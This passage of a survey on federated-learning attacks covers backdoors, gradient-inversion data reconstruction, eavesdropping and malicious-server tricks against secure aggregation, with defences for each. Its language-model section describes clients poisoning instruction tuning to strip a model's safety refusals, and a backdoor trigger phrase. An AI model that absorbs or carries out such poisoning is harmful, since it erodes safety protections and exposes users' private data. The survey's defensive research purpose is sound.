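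Wang and colleagues ran five tasks, with between 200 and 80,000 clients, and report success with 0.5% to 1% of clients malicious. Depending on the size of the federation, 0.5% is between one client and 400. They are concerned that the errors would fall mainly on small groups, such as people with unusual handwriting or traditional dress. They don't claim that the harm would be widespread, since the attack targets inputs that few users ever submit.

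They also argue from theory that backdoors are hard to rule out. If an evasion attack can change a model's answer by altering an input slightly, then under certain conditions a change to the weights of one layer can produce the same wrong answer on the unaltered input. The new weights must leave the layer's output as it was for every ordinary example, and for each rare example must give the output that the altered input would have given. This is a set of linear equations. When they have a solution, the smallest one satisfies

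$$\lVert W - W' \rVert \le \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{\rho}$$

where $W$ and $W'$ are the old and new weights, $\varepsilon$ bounds the alterations to the inputs, $N$ is the number of rare examples, and $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of the layer's inputs, which is close to zero when some examples look nearly alike to that layer. So a model that small alterations can fool is also one that a small change of weights can backdoor. Wang and colleagues call their conditions mild, but the proof needs the layer to have at least as many inputs as there are examples, ordinary and rare together. With tens of thousands of training pictures, few layers are that wide. The theorem explains why backdoors are plausible in large networks, and the experiments carry more of the weight.

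### Language models

Much of the later research uses the same kinds of test. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for comparing backdoor attacks, covers image classification, sentiment analysis and next-word prediction. For next-word prediction, its trigger is "pasta from Astoria tastes" and the planted word is "delicious". Bagdasaryan and colleagues were able to halve the size of their update with this variant, so it may make attacks look somewhat easier to hide than an average phrase would. For images, the benchmark can use a fixed white patch. Other researchers are trying to move beyond such patches. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026), for example, presents a backdoor attack that takes account of what a picture means.

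An attack on local training can do more harm than planting a restaurant review when clients jointly tune a large language model to follow instructions, because this training also teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a few clients could undo the refusals. Ten clients with 500 examples each tuned the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 for 100 rounds, and the server picked three clients at random for each round. Seven clients were honest, and the other three trained on harmful requests paired with answers that complied.

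Such data are easy to obtain, because public datasets made for safety research contain labelled examples of unsafe answers and an ordinary language model can generate more. The attackers used the normal training program and did not enlarge their updates.

Ye and colleagues then gave the finished model a standard set of harmful requests and had another model judge the answers. Without attackers, 66% of the answers were safe. That fell to 26% when attackers used public data and to 11% when they generated their data. Helpfulness scores on ordinary questions hardly changed, so a test of general quality would have missed the drop in safety. Ye and colleagues report a 70% reduction in safety in the abstract, but the largest drop in the main results is about 55 percentage points. The effect was similar with 50 and 100 clients when 30% of them were malicious.

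The attack is hard to detect because malicious and honest updates look alike. An honest client trains the model to answer ordinary requests directly and in detail, and a malicious client trains it to answer harmful requests the same way. The best of six existing defences raised the share of safe answers only from 26% to 28%, and in a related test one of the six excluded two honest clients.

The study is limited evidence for the case because three of its ten clients were attackers, which is a large share. With three clients drawn per round, about 71% of rounds included at least one attacker. The model was also not very safe without an attack, and only 43% of its answers passed when the honest clients used a different set of conversations.

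Ye and colleagues also found a remedy that doesn't require identifying the attackers. After the last round, the server trained the combined model for another 500 steps on 1,000 examples of good behaviour written by a separate language model. The share of safe answers rose from 26% to 84%, higher than in a model trained without any attack, without making the model less helpful. The server was able to repair the model after the attack had entered it but before it affected users. This worked because the server knew in advance which behaviour to restore. If the attackers had taught the model to recommend one company's product whenever a user mentioned headaches, the server would have had no reason to include examples about headaches.

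### Free-riding

A free-rider exploits the same lack of checks by skipping training and disguising an empty update as a real one. Liang and colleagues, who call this hitchhiking, rate the risk as low because it does little harm to the final model, but they warn that it can slow training badly. If seven of ten equal clients each send a change of 0.1 and three free-riders send a change of zero, the average is 0.07 instead of 0.1, so the model needs more rounds to make the same progress. A free-rider that also overstates how much data it has slows training further.

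## The case that the exchange of updates is the weakest phase

A client that trains honestly still has to send its update to the server. The update carries traces of the client's private data, and it crosses home wi-fi, phone masts and internet providers' equipment that neither side controls. An attacker may therefore only need to eavesdrop on the connection, without hijacking a phone or breaking into the server.

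The upload is usually the more sensitive message in the exchange, because it contains one client's update and anything it reveals concerns that client. The download contains the shared model, which draws on the data of every client so far and goes out to all clients in the round. Anyone who copies a download gets a usable model without helping to train it, and with two consecutive downloads they can subtract the first from the second to get the round's combined update. In a federation of phones, though, the download is hardly secret, because millions of phones may receive it.

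### Why an update leaks

The clearest leak comes from a fully connected layer, in which every neuron takes in every input. A neuron with two inputs computes $z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$, where the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and the bias $b$ are parameters. Training requires the gradient of the error $L$ with respect to each parameter, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,x_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}$$

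Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient leaves the input:

$$x_i = \frac{\partial L/\partial w_i}{\partial L/\partial b}$$

Suppose the input is (3, 5) and the bias gradient is 0.2. The weight gradients are then 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and 0.2 × 5 = 1.0. Someone who sees these three gradients can recover the exact input by computing 0.6/0.2 = 3 and 1.0/0.2 = 5, without knowing the weights, the label or the error. This also works if the client takes one training step and sends the change in its parameters instead of the gradient, because the step size multiplies every number equally and cancels in the division. The method fails only if the bias gradient is zero.

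Averaging over several examples blurs the result. If a second example, (1, 9), has a bias gradient of 0.6, the average bias gradient is 0.4, and the average weight gradients are (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6 and (1.0 + 5.4)/2 = 3.2. Division now gives (1.5, 8), a blend of one quarter of the first example and three quarters of the second. If the second bias gradient were −0.1 instead, division would give (5, 1), which doesn't lie between the two examples. But a real layer has many neurons, and each blends the examples in its own proportions. If only one example activates a certain neuron, the others contribute nothing to its gradients, and division returns that example exactly.

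*Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister et al., 2020) extended the single-layer result to whole networks. If a network starts with fully connected layers, an attacker can work backwards from one layer to the next and recover a single input exactly, as long as each layer has at least one non-zero gradient to divide by. Image classifiers rarely start with fully connected layers, but many end with one, and there the division yields that layer's input, a processed version of the picture.

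Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) pointed out in *iDLG* that the last layer's gradients also reveal the label. With the standard classification loss, the gradient for each class score is the probability the model gave that class, minus 1 if the class is correct. If the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the second is correct, the gradients are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1. Only the correct class has a negative gradient, so the gradients from a single example reveal its label with certainty.

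Text leaks through the embedding layer, which stores a separate row of parameters for each word. Only the rows for words in the batch change, a leak that McMahan and colleagues acknowledged in their footnote. Melis, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, used it to build a membership test. If every word of a given review appears among the changed rows, the attacker concludes that the review was in the batch. The test never missed a review that was in the batch, but false alarms were more common in larger batches because they cover more of the vocabulary. The attacker's positive answers were right 92% of the time with 32 health-care reviews in a batch, but only 62% of the time with 512.

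### Searching for data that fit the gradient

Where division doesn't work, an attacker can search. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, start with random noise as a dummy input $x'$ and a random dummy label $y'$. They run both through the model, compute the gradient that the dummy pair would have produced, and compare it with the client's real gradient $\nabla W$. Then they adjust the dummy pair to bring the two gradients closer, and repeat. The model's parameters $W$ stay fixed throughout, so the procedure is ordinary training turned around. In symbols, the attacker looks for

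$$\arg\min_{x',\,y'} \;\bigl\lVert \nabla_W\, \ell(F(x', W), y') - \nabla W \bigr\rVert^2$$

where $F$ is the model and $\ell$ its loss. The attacker needs the gradient and a copy of the model, but no other knowledge of the client's data.

The recovered pictures, which included faces and house numbers, were nearly identical to the originals. For text, Zhu and colleagues recovered most of the wording of three sentences from a conference web page, using the gradients of BERT, a language model, within 30 steps. Larger batches took longer, partly because a gradient doesn't record the order of the examples, so the search can switch back and forth between orderings. They avoided this by adjusting one example at a time.

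Their conditions favoured the attacker. The search needs a smooth model, so they replaced the usual activation function, whose slope jumps at zero, with a smooth one. They argued that the attack could happen at any point in training, but all their experiments used randomly initialised weights. Adding noise to the gradients stopped the attack only when there was enough noise to cut the model's accuracy from 76.3% to 45.3%.

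Geiping and colleagues changed the measure of closeness. The length of a gradient mostly reflects how well the model already handles an example, and its direction says more about what the example contains. They therefore compared only the directions, using

$$\arg\min_{x \in [0,1]^n} \; 1 - \frac{\langle g(x),\, g^* \rangle}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g^*\rVert} + \alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(x)$$

where $g^*$ is the observed gradient and $g(x)$ is the gradient for a candidate picture $x$. The fraction equals 1 when both point the same way, whatever their lengths. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the search prefers smooth pictures to speckled ones, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly.

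They tested both methods on small photographs and scored the results in decibels of similarity to the original, where higher is better. On a small untrained network, which offers ideal conditions for the attack, the older method scored 46 and theirs 18. On a trained ResNet, a common type of image network and a more realistic target, the older method scored 7 and produced nothing useful, while theirs scored 14 and produced recognisable pictures.

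Later attacks build on these two formulas. *TIP* (2026), a defence paper, still describes the attack with either squared distance or direction as the measure. For text, the attacker searches over embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, and then picks the nearest real words, as Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation*. Success depends heavily on how clients train, and *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) reports that several local steps per round already make this kind of search much harder.

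### An outsider on an open link

Suppose a hospital exchanges messages with the server over an unencrypted connection. An eavesdropper at a router between them can read the model's parameters from the download and the hospital's update from the upload, and the addresses on the messages show who sent the update. The eavesdropper then has everything gradient matching requires. If the hospital uploads its whole retrained model instead, the eavesdropper can subtract the downloaded parameters to get the update.

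*Stealing Secrecy from Outside* (2022) shows that an outsider at an intermediary node that relays gradients can recover inputs pixel by pixel without the model's parameters. The linear-layer example makes this plausible, since dividing the gradients there required no knowledge of the weights. *EGIA* (2023), short for external gradient inversion attack, develops the idea and reports success on several real datasets when the client and server are both honest. It also analyses the harder case in which the attacker has only the gradients.

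Both attacks require the relay to read what it passes on, which transport encryption prevents. The client checks a certificate that proves the server's identity, and the two agree on a secret key to encrypt everything they send. They also attach an authentication code to each piece so the receiver can detect any alteration. A router on the path receives only encrypted data, so an attacker there can't begin either division or gradient matching. External gradient inversion therefore threatens federations that skip encryption or let a gateway decrypt messages along the way, as a hub for household sensors might.

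Encryption protects a client only if the party at the other end is the server. A man in the middle poses as the server to the client and as the client to the server, agrees on a key with each, and reads everything they send. Certificates are meant to prevent this, but *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes a case where they failed. An attacker compromised an authority that issues certificates and obtained a false certificate for Google, which allowed the Iranian government to spy on traffic to Google inside Iran until the certificate was revoked. A few hospitals that know each other can reduce this risk by exchanging certificates in advance and accepting no others.

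Ordinary encryption is poorly suited to one design, over-the-air federated learning. Devices transmit their updates at the same moment as analogue radio signals, which add up in the air, so the server's antenna receives the sum directly. Encrypted signals wouldn't add up to anything useful. *Over-the-Air Federated Learning with Privacy Protection via Correlated Additive Perturbations* (2022) considers an eavesdropper who stands close to one device and hears it better than the others. Its remedy is noise that the devices coordinate among themselves. This noise can largely cancel in the server's sum, much as the masks do in secure aggregation, while still covering the signal near any one device. *Toward Secure and Private Over-the-Air Federated Learning* (2022) notes that earlier work on eavesdropping had dealt only with digitally coded transmissions.

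### What encryption leaves visible

An outsider who can't read an encrypted message can still see when it passes, how large it is and which device sent it. An update usually takes four bytes per parameter, so a model with ten million parameters produces an upload of about 40 megabytes. A training round is also easy to recognise, because the model arrives in a burst, the device sends and receives almost nothing while it trains, and the update leaves in another burst.

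In *FLARE*, Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested what an eavesdropper could learn from such traffic. Three devices (a laptop, a MacBook and a small computing board) trained models over encrypted wi-fi while the researchers recorded packets at the access point. Their program used about five minutes of packet sizes and timings to identify whether a device was training a convolutional network, the usual type for images, or a recurrent one, which processes sequences step by step. They report F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one number, with 1 as perfect. The scores were at least 0.98 when the traffic came only from familiar types of model, and about 0.9 when it also included unfamiliar ones.

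The test was fairly easy. The convolutional models trained on images and included large standard networks, while the recurrent models were custom-built and trained on sequences. The program may therefore have recognised differences in size or task as much as in type. Shuvo and colleagues also assumed that each device trained only one model at a time and kept a fixed hardware address, but many phones now change theirs regularly.

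Mobile networks hide more, since 5G encryption prevents an outsider from seeing even the individual packets. But the base station sends unencrypted announcements of which device may transmit, when and how much, and anyone nearby with a suitable radio can decode them. In *FLINT* (2026), Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain used these announcements to distinguish convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers, with an average F1 score of 0.93. 5G devices change their temporary identifiers, so the attack first had to link old identifiers to new ones by their timing. The test again used only three devices, this time with a single base station.

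Learning the type of model helps an attacker only modestly. Every client already knows it, and anyone who joins a large phone federation can learn it too. The wi-fi and 5G studies both argue that it could help an attacker choose a more damaging follow-up attack, but a fingerprint by itself reveals no training data. *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (2025) goes a little further, trying to identify whether a client is training on text, audio or video.

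The pattern of participation may matter more. If a clinic joins the rounds of a model for a rare disease, its traffic suggests that it treats such patients. *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for IoT* (2026) warns that the timing of updates from household devices can show which devices are active and when people are at home, especially on slow networks where each transmission stands out. Clients can pad all messages to the same length and send them at random times, but this uses more bandwidth and adds delay. Some wireless designs also use a friendly jammer, a transmitter whose noise stops an eavesdropper from noticing that a phone is sending anything.

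### Altering and blocking messages

On a link without authentication, a man in the middle can also change updates. *Thermo-FL* (2026) distinguishes this attacker, who has no update of their own and disturbs honest ones on their way to the server, from a malicious client. The attacker can alter the updates of every client whose traffic passes through the same point. In the earlier example of model replacement, a lone client among ten had to send a change of 10 to move the average by 1. Someone who controls the link for all ten can achieve the same effect by adding 1 to each update, so that no single update stands out. An attacker who altered the downloads instead would have many of the powers of a malicious server.

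*SecureDrive-FL* (2026), a design for monitoring drivers, tries to detect such changes after they happen. The server tests each new model on a small set of clean examples and keeps a running average of the error and its usual spread so that it can detect a sudden jump. This should catch an attacker who spoils the model, but a backdoor leaves the error on clean examples almost unchanged. Authentication handles both cases better because the server can reject an altered message before including it in the combined model, without judging whether its contents look suspicious.

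Encryption cannot guarantee that a network will deliver a message. Li and colleagues cite research in which attackers cut bandwidth and delayed responses, which slowed training and made the model worse. In wireless federations, an attacker can jam the radio channel, and *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* describes simulations in which jamming cut some devices off from the rest and reduced accuracy.

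Blocking selected clients can also steer the model. Take again the three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples, whose updates of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.2 moved a parameter from 1.00 to 0.96. If an attacker blocks the largest client and the server carries on without it, the parameter goes to

$$1.00 + \frac{100}{400}(0.5) + \frac{300}{400}(0.1) = 1.20$$

The attacker has reversed the direction of the change without reading or forging any messages. It needs some idea of how each client's update would move the model, and it can't choose the result as freely as a poisoner can. A server can wait for late updates or offer a second channel, but phones drop out of rounds so often that a blocked phone may look like one that has been unplugged from its charger.

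### Outsiders and insiders

Lyu and colleagues consider insiders generally more dangerous than outsiders, because a place inside the system lets an attacker do more. This holds for the exchange of updates wherever the federation encrypts its traffic properly. An eavesdropper can at best read what the server receives anyway. Feng and colleagues treat the server and the eavesdropper as one attacker, who either controls the server or listens to the link, and the mathematics of the attack is the same in both cases. But the server receives readable updates as part of the protocol unless secure aggregation hides them, while an eavesdropper must first break or bypass the encryption.

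The case for the exchange as the weakest phase is therefore much stronger if it includes the people who are supposed to receive the messages. Clients are among them. Every client can read the download, and Melis and colleagues describe how a client can use it to study the others. The client saves the shared model from two successive rounds and takes the difference, which is the weighted sum of all updates. It then subtracts its own part:

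$$\sum_{k \neq a} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k = (w_{t+1} - w_t) - \frac{n_a}{n}\,\Delta_a$$

Here $a$ is the curious client. In the three-client example, the parameter moved by −0.04, and the smallest client contributed 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The others together must have contributed −0.04 − 0.05 = −0.09. Dividing by their 0.9 share of the data gives −0.1, the average of their updates. The client can do this without intercepting anything or breaking any rules. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent the subtraction, because the client needs only the sum.

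The method requires two successive models and a known share of the data. Hospitals that take part in every round usually have both models, and they also know their share if all participants are weighted equally. A phone in a federation as large as Gboard's would rarely receive two models in a row, and the sum of updates would cover thousands of other phones.

The sum of the other clients' updates is also useful to a poisoner, because it is the unknown term in the model replacement attack. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) observes that clients' updates change less and less between rounds as the model approaches its final state. A client could therefore subtract its own update from last round's total and use the result to estimate the others' sum for this round, which would make the replacement more exact.

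### Inferring traits from updates

Melis and colleagues studied whether a client could learn facts about other clients' data that are unrelated to the model's task. For example, while the model is learning to tell men from women, the attacking client might try to learn whether the people in someone else's photographs wear glasses. The attacker needs some photographs of its own, labelled as with or without glasses. In each round it runs both kinds through the current shared model and records the gradients. It then trains a classifier to tell the two sets of gradients apart and applies it to the updates it has obtained by subtraction.

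They measured success by AUC, the chance that the classifier gives a higher score to a batch with the trait than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. With one attacker and one victim, the attack on the gender model scored 0.94 for glasses and 1.0 for sunglasses. The attack works because the early layers of a network learn to separate pictures by many visible features, including ones the final answer doesn't use. In those tests, though, every picture in a batch with the trait had it, which makes detection easier. When only half of a batch showed a particular person, the score stayed above 0.8 for three of the five people tested. With Yelp reviews of businesses, the attack scored above 0.95 at recognising an author even when that author had written only 30% of the batch.

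Because updates arrive round by round, the attacker can also learn when something changes. In one test, Melis and colleagues included photographs of one person in the victim's data during only some periods of training, and used the classifier to track the person's presence. If someone uploads photographs after a trip and a new face appears in the updates straight away, the attacker can learn something about the trip from the timing.

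These attacks worked best in very small groups. On images, the attack's score fell once there were more than about a dozen participants, although on text it still recognised many review authors with 30 participants. FedAvg also gives the attacker less information, because each update combines many local steps over a client's whole dataset. Melis and colleagues still detected a person's photographs under FedAvg.

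An attacker can improve its chances by changing the updates it sends. Melis and colleagues had the attacker train its copy of the model both on the official task and on recognising the trait. Its updates then pushed the shared model to separate people with the trait from people without it, which made honest clients' later updates easier to classify. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) applies a similar idea to gradient inversion, where a client manipulates its own updates to reconstruct other clients' data. It reports that standard defences against poisoning and against privacy attacks can fail to stop this client, and may even increase the leak.

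Research has since largely moved from traits to whole training examples, but property inference hasn't disappeared. Raj P V and colleagues list a more recent version that recovers private properties from the shared model even with secure aggregation. They also list source inference, which tries to identify the client that holds a given record. Client-level differential privacy would limit all of these attacks because it bounds the effect of each client's whole contribution. Melis and colleagues tried it, but their model never learned its task. The method is designed for thousands of users, and a group of ten hospitals has too few updates for the noise to average out.

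## The case that the aggregating server is the weakest point

The server receives the updates, chooses which clients take part in each round, and writes the model they train on their private data. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) add in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* that the server can usually admit new clients, including fake ones it controls. They consider this imbalance of power the root cause of the privacy problem, because clients can verify little of what the server does.

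### Curious servers, malicious servers and intruders

A curious server can try gradient matching on each client's update unless secure aggregation lets it see only the sum. But even a server that follows the protocol has usually designed the model. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) counts a server as honest-but-curious even though the server prescribes an architecture that makes clients' images easier to recover. The added parts, trainable embeddings that mark each image patch's position, also improve the model's accuracy, so a client could easily take them for ordinary engineering.

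A malicious server also manipulates the model or the choice of clients. This could happen without the company ordering it. Boenisch and colleagues cite research that two or three employees can typically approve a change to a company's code, so a few colluding employees might be enough. They could attack in a few rounds and run the rest honestly, so that training still produces a good model.

An intruder can also break into an honest company's server, and the company's contracts and reputation don't restrain the intruder. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ARES* that a temporary breach is enough for their attack. An intruder who can only copy stored updates has the powers of a curious server, while one who can alter the outgoing model has those of a malicious server. Some of the attacks below need one round, while others need ten or more, which gives the operator longer to notice.

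Researchers disagree about whether to plan for a malicious server, which alters the model to extract private data, or an honest-but-curious one, which only tries to infer data from the updates it receives. Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *Robbing the Fed*, find it contrived to assume that a server seeking private data would leave the model unchanged. *TIGER* (2026) treats the honest-but-curious server as the more realistic attacker because clients may be able to detect changes by auditing the model. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) also sets malicious servers aside, partly because client audits could expose them. The audit argument depends on clients actually checking the model.

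### Planted layers and trap weights

Dividing a neuron's weight gradients by its bias gradient returns the input exactly if only one example activated the neuron, and a blend if several did. Fowl and colleagues designed a layer that undoes the blending. Every neuron in it measures the same property of a picture, such as average brightness, but each has a different threshold. A picture activates all the neurons whose thresholds lie below its brightness. Two neurons with neighbouring thresholds therefore respond to the same pictures, except for any whose brightness lies between the two. Subtracting one neuron's gradients from the other's cancels the shared pictures, and division recovers what is left:

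$$x = \frac{g^W_l - g^W_{l+1}}{g^b_l - g^b_{l+1}}$$

Here $g^W_l$ and $g^b_l$ are the weight and bias gradients of neuron $l$. The result is exact if one picture lies between the thresholds.

The two inputs from the earlier example, (3, 5) and (1, 9), can be read as two-pixel pictures with average brightness 4 and 5. A neuron with threshold 3.5 responds to both, so its average gradients are again 0.4 for the bias and (0.6, 3.2) for the weights, and dividing the second by the first gives only a blend of the two pictures. A neuron with threshold 4.5 responds only to (1, 9), and its averages are 0.3 and (0.3, 2.7). Subtracting these from the first neuron's averages leaves 0.1 and (0.3, 0.5), and dividing again gives the first picture, (3, 5). The calculation requires each picture to produce the same error signal at both neurons, which the server can arrange through the weights of the next layer.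 The server must also know roughly how brightness varies among the clients' pictures to space the thresholds well.

Fowl and colleagues put a layer with 128 thresholds in front of a standard image network and recovered most of a batch of 64 photographs almost perfectly. Their average score was about 76 decibels, whereas the best earlier search method had averaged 13 on batches of only eight. For very large batches, they narrowed the target to a single small range of brightness, which added only about 1% to the network's parameters. They recovered a photograph of a minibus from a gradient averaged over 16,384 photographs, and it was sharp enough that they blanked out the licence plate before publishing it. They calculate that, with a well-chosen range, the server can expect to recover one photograph from about every four batches, whatever the batch size.

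The server can still recover clients' photographs from the sum of their updates. A sum over ten clients with 100 photographs each leaks as much as one client's gradient over 1,000 photographs. Secure aggregation then hides only which client a recovered photograph came from, and a detail in the photograph, such as a licence plate, may reveal that anyway.

However, the planted layer is easy to notice because image networks rarely begin with a fully connected layer. *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) points out that the standard loading functions in PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two main machine-learning libraries, either raise an error or ignore parameters for a layer that the client's model lacks. This protects hospitals that agree on a model and define it themselves. It helps much less when the server also supplies the training program, which is usually the case for phones. A server could also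 include the layer from the start and let it train normally until someone sends out the malicious values.

Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021), in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, kept the architecture and changed only the weights. Their "trap weights" make each neuron inactive for most inputs, so it often activates for only one example in a batch. Dividing the neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient then recovers that example. From batches of 100, they recovered more than half of the photographs and more than 65% of film reviews without error. The attacker needs a small sample of similar data.

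In an image network, the server also has to make the early layers copy their input, so that the image reaches the fully connected layer intact. Boenisch and colleagues assumed inputs between 0 and 1. Gong and colleagues note that networks often centre their inputs on zero instead, and the usual activation function then sets the negative values to zero, which damages the copy.

### Amplified gradients

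A malicious server can also make one example dominate the averaged gradient. *Fishing for User Data in Large-Batch Federated Learning via Gradient Magnification* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) shows how to do this by changing only the last layer. When a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, the gradient for that class's score is 0.999 − 1 = −0.001. When the probability is 0.001, the gradient is −0.999, nearly a thousand times as large. The server therefore adjusts the last layer so that, ideally, the model gets one picture in the batch badly wrong and the others right. Almost all of the averaged gradient then comes from that picture, so the server can apply gradient matching as if the batch contained only that picture.

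Suppose a batch contains several pictures of goldfish. The server picks one internal feature and sets a cutoff so that the model fails only on goldfish whose value lies below it. If the server knows how the feature is distributed, it can choose a cutoff that isolates exactly one goldfish with a probability of at least $1/e$, or about 37%. It can learn the distribution from other clients' updates, so the attack suits a federation of phones, where the server may never see the same phone twice. A hospital that takes part in every round is easier to attack, because the server can move the cutoff each time and roughly halve the number of pictures below it. Isolating one picture from 256 took eight rounds on average, which is consistent with repeated halving because $2^8 = 256$.

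After isolating a picture's gradient, the attacker must still reconstruct the picture from it. In batches of 32, the best reconstructions scored about 17 decibels, compared with 14 for gradient matching alone, and were much less accurate than the near-exact copies that the planted layer produced. Pictures with extreme feature values take the fewest rounds to isolate, and Wen and colleagues worry that these may often show members of under-represented groups.

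### Why secure aggregation is not enough

Secure aggregation hides each client's update, but the server can influence the updates because clients compute them from the model it sends. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) describes an attack in which the server sends different models to different clients in the same round. The target gets the ordinary model, while all other clients get one that produces zero gradients whatever their data, for example because the neurons in one layer never activate. The protocol then adds up the updates correctly, and the total is the target's update. The attack works with any number of clients, even if the cryptography is perfect.

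The other clients could notice that all their gradients are zero and leave the round, and the server would then have too few participants to unmask anything. Pasquini and colleagues therefore designed a subtler attack that uses as few as two parameters out of millions. In the target's copy of the model, these parameters receive a gradient only if a chosen picture is in the batch, while in the other clients' copies they never receive one. The server can then learn from these two entries in the sum whether the target holds the picture. The attack was about 99% accurate for batches of up to 128. It never missed the chosen picture, though similar pictures sometimes caused false positives.

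Clients can defeat both attacks by confirming that they all hold the same model. They can exchange signed fingerprints of it through the server, which can't forge the signatures. Pasquini and colleagues also propose building the check into secure aggregation by having each pair of clients derive its mask from both a shared secret and the model. Two clients with the same model still derive the same mask, such as the 58 that hid the values 7 and 12 in the earlier example. The server then gets the true sum, 19. If the server has sent them different models, one may derive 58 and the other 31. They then send 65 and 81, and the server gets a meaningless total of 46.

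This check requires no extra messages, but clients need a trustworthy way to learn one another's public keys. It shows only that the models match, so a server can still send the same planted layer or amplified gradients to every client. Pasquini and colleagues consider the problem open in asynchronous systems, where clients train different versions of the model at their own pace.

*Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes a stricter protocol that reveals an entry of the sum to the server only if enough honest clients contributed to it. This blocks attacks in which all clients but one send zeros. It may be less effective against the brightness layer, because many clients contribute to each entry and the leak comes from subtracting one entry from another.

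The server can also surround its target with fake clients. In an attack that Boenisch and colleagues published in 2023, the server selects one real client, fills the remaining places with fakes and has them all send zeros. Checking that all clients have the same model doesn't prevent this, because the server controls the fakes' answers. As evidence that the attack is practical, they cite Google researchers who added 189 of their own devices to Gboard's training for a research project. Isolating one phone in a round of 6,500 would take 6,499 fakes, so the server would need far more devices or a much smaller round.

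Fake clients also weaken differential privacy when each client adds only part of the noise. If each of 100 clients is supposed to add a hundredth of the intended variance but 99 are fake, the real client's update is protected by noise with only a tenth of the intended standard deviation. Boenisch and colleagues recovered recognisable pictures and text under these conditions.

They also found that the noise protected some examples less than others. Clipping limits the total size of an update, so an example that produces a large gradient at one neuron and small ones elsewhere may escape clipping and stand out from the noise. They advise people to join only if they trust the server or add enough noise to be safe without relying on noise from others. Wen and colleagues also consider noise added on the client's device the best defence, but it makes the model less accurate.

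### What clients can detect

Wang and Li argue that malicious servers are not a serious threat in practice, because an attack can't be both highly effective and well hidden. Hand-designed manipulations leave patterns, such as filters that merely copy their input or rows of identical weights. The hardest attack to detect is SEER, in which the server trains the manipulation instead. SEER isolated one image from a batch of 512 more than 90% of the time. But it needs batch normalisation, which makes each example's gradient depend on the rest of the batch. Many newer networks no longer use batch normalisation, and it often works badly in federated learning. SEER also works poorly when clients take many local training steps, which overwrite the server's changes.

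They also built a detector. Before real training begins, the client takes five training steps on 128 of its own examples and looks for abnormal jumps in the most vulnerable layers. This took less than a second on a powerful desktop graphics card, not a phone. The detector's score for an honest model stayed below 4,000 throughout training, while a model altered with Wen and colleagues' method reached almost 100 billion. However, this attack is one of the easiest to spot because it sets most of the last layer to zero. The main results include no comparable test against SEER.

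Attackers are adapting to such checks. *MAUI* (2025) considers a server that receives updates only for the model's final classification layers and whose parameters must pass anomaly detection. In *ARES*, Gong and colleagues leave the architecture unchanged. They use thresholds to separate the signals that reach a fully connected layer deep in the network, then reconstruct the picture from each signal. A signal normally contains too few numbers to determine the picture, but most photographs can be described by a set of values that are nearly all zero, so the attacker can look for the simplest picture that fits. They expect to recover over 80% of a batch of 384 pictures with two fully connected layers of 1,024 neurons each, and their measured recovery rates were close to such predictions.

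Those tests used small four-layer networks. The attack also makes every convolutional layer after the first copy its input, and gives every neuron in a fully connected layer the same weights. One quick check that Wang and Li describe examines only the first convolutional layer, which Gong and colleagues fill with ordinary random values. A client that also looked for copying in later convolutional layers, or for identical rows of weights in fully connected layers, would have a better chance of detecting the attack.

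The attacker also often can't tell a correct reconstruction from a false one, and *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this weakness. Blended faces are easy to spot, but a blend of two people's ages and incomes may look like a third person's record. An earlier attack recovered nearly 1,000 correct records from a client after four rounds, along with about 430 false ones that the attacker couldn't identify.

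Their method also uses thresholds to cut the client's data into slices. For each slice, the server obtains a weighted sum of the records in it. In the next round, the server cuts the slice into smaller ones and changes the model, which changes the weights. If every smaller slice holds at most one record, the server can rescale the new sums and add them up to get the old one. If two records still share a slice, their weights will almost certainly have changed by different factors, so no rescaling will reproduce the old sum and the server has to cut again. The test requires the records in a slice to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

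The attack, published in April 2026, recovered all 2,048 records of an income dataset in 11 rounds and produced no false ones, but its threat model is demanding. The server must be malicious, although it changes only the model's parameters and needs no data similar to the clients', only the possible range of each feature. Clients must accept the model without checking it, even though every neuron in the first layer has the same weights. In the main experiments, each client also used a small fully connected network and had to take part in round after round, each time sending a single gradient computed on all its data. A group of hospitals that doesn't check the model could meet these conditions, but the average Gboard phone trains only about twice. Diana and colleagues leave tests against privacy defences to later work.

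In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026), the attack needs only one round, and one malicious version works without any sample of similar data. Here too, the attack works only if the client sends a single gradient instead of taking several local steps.

### Trusted hardware and public logs

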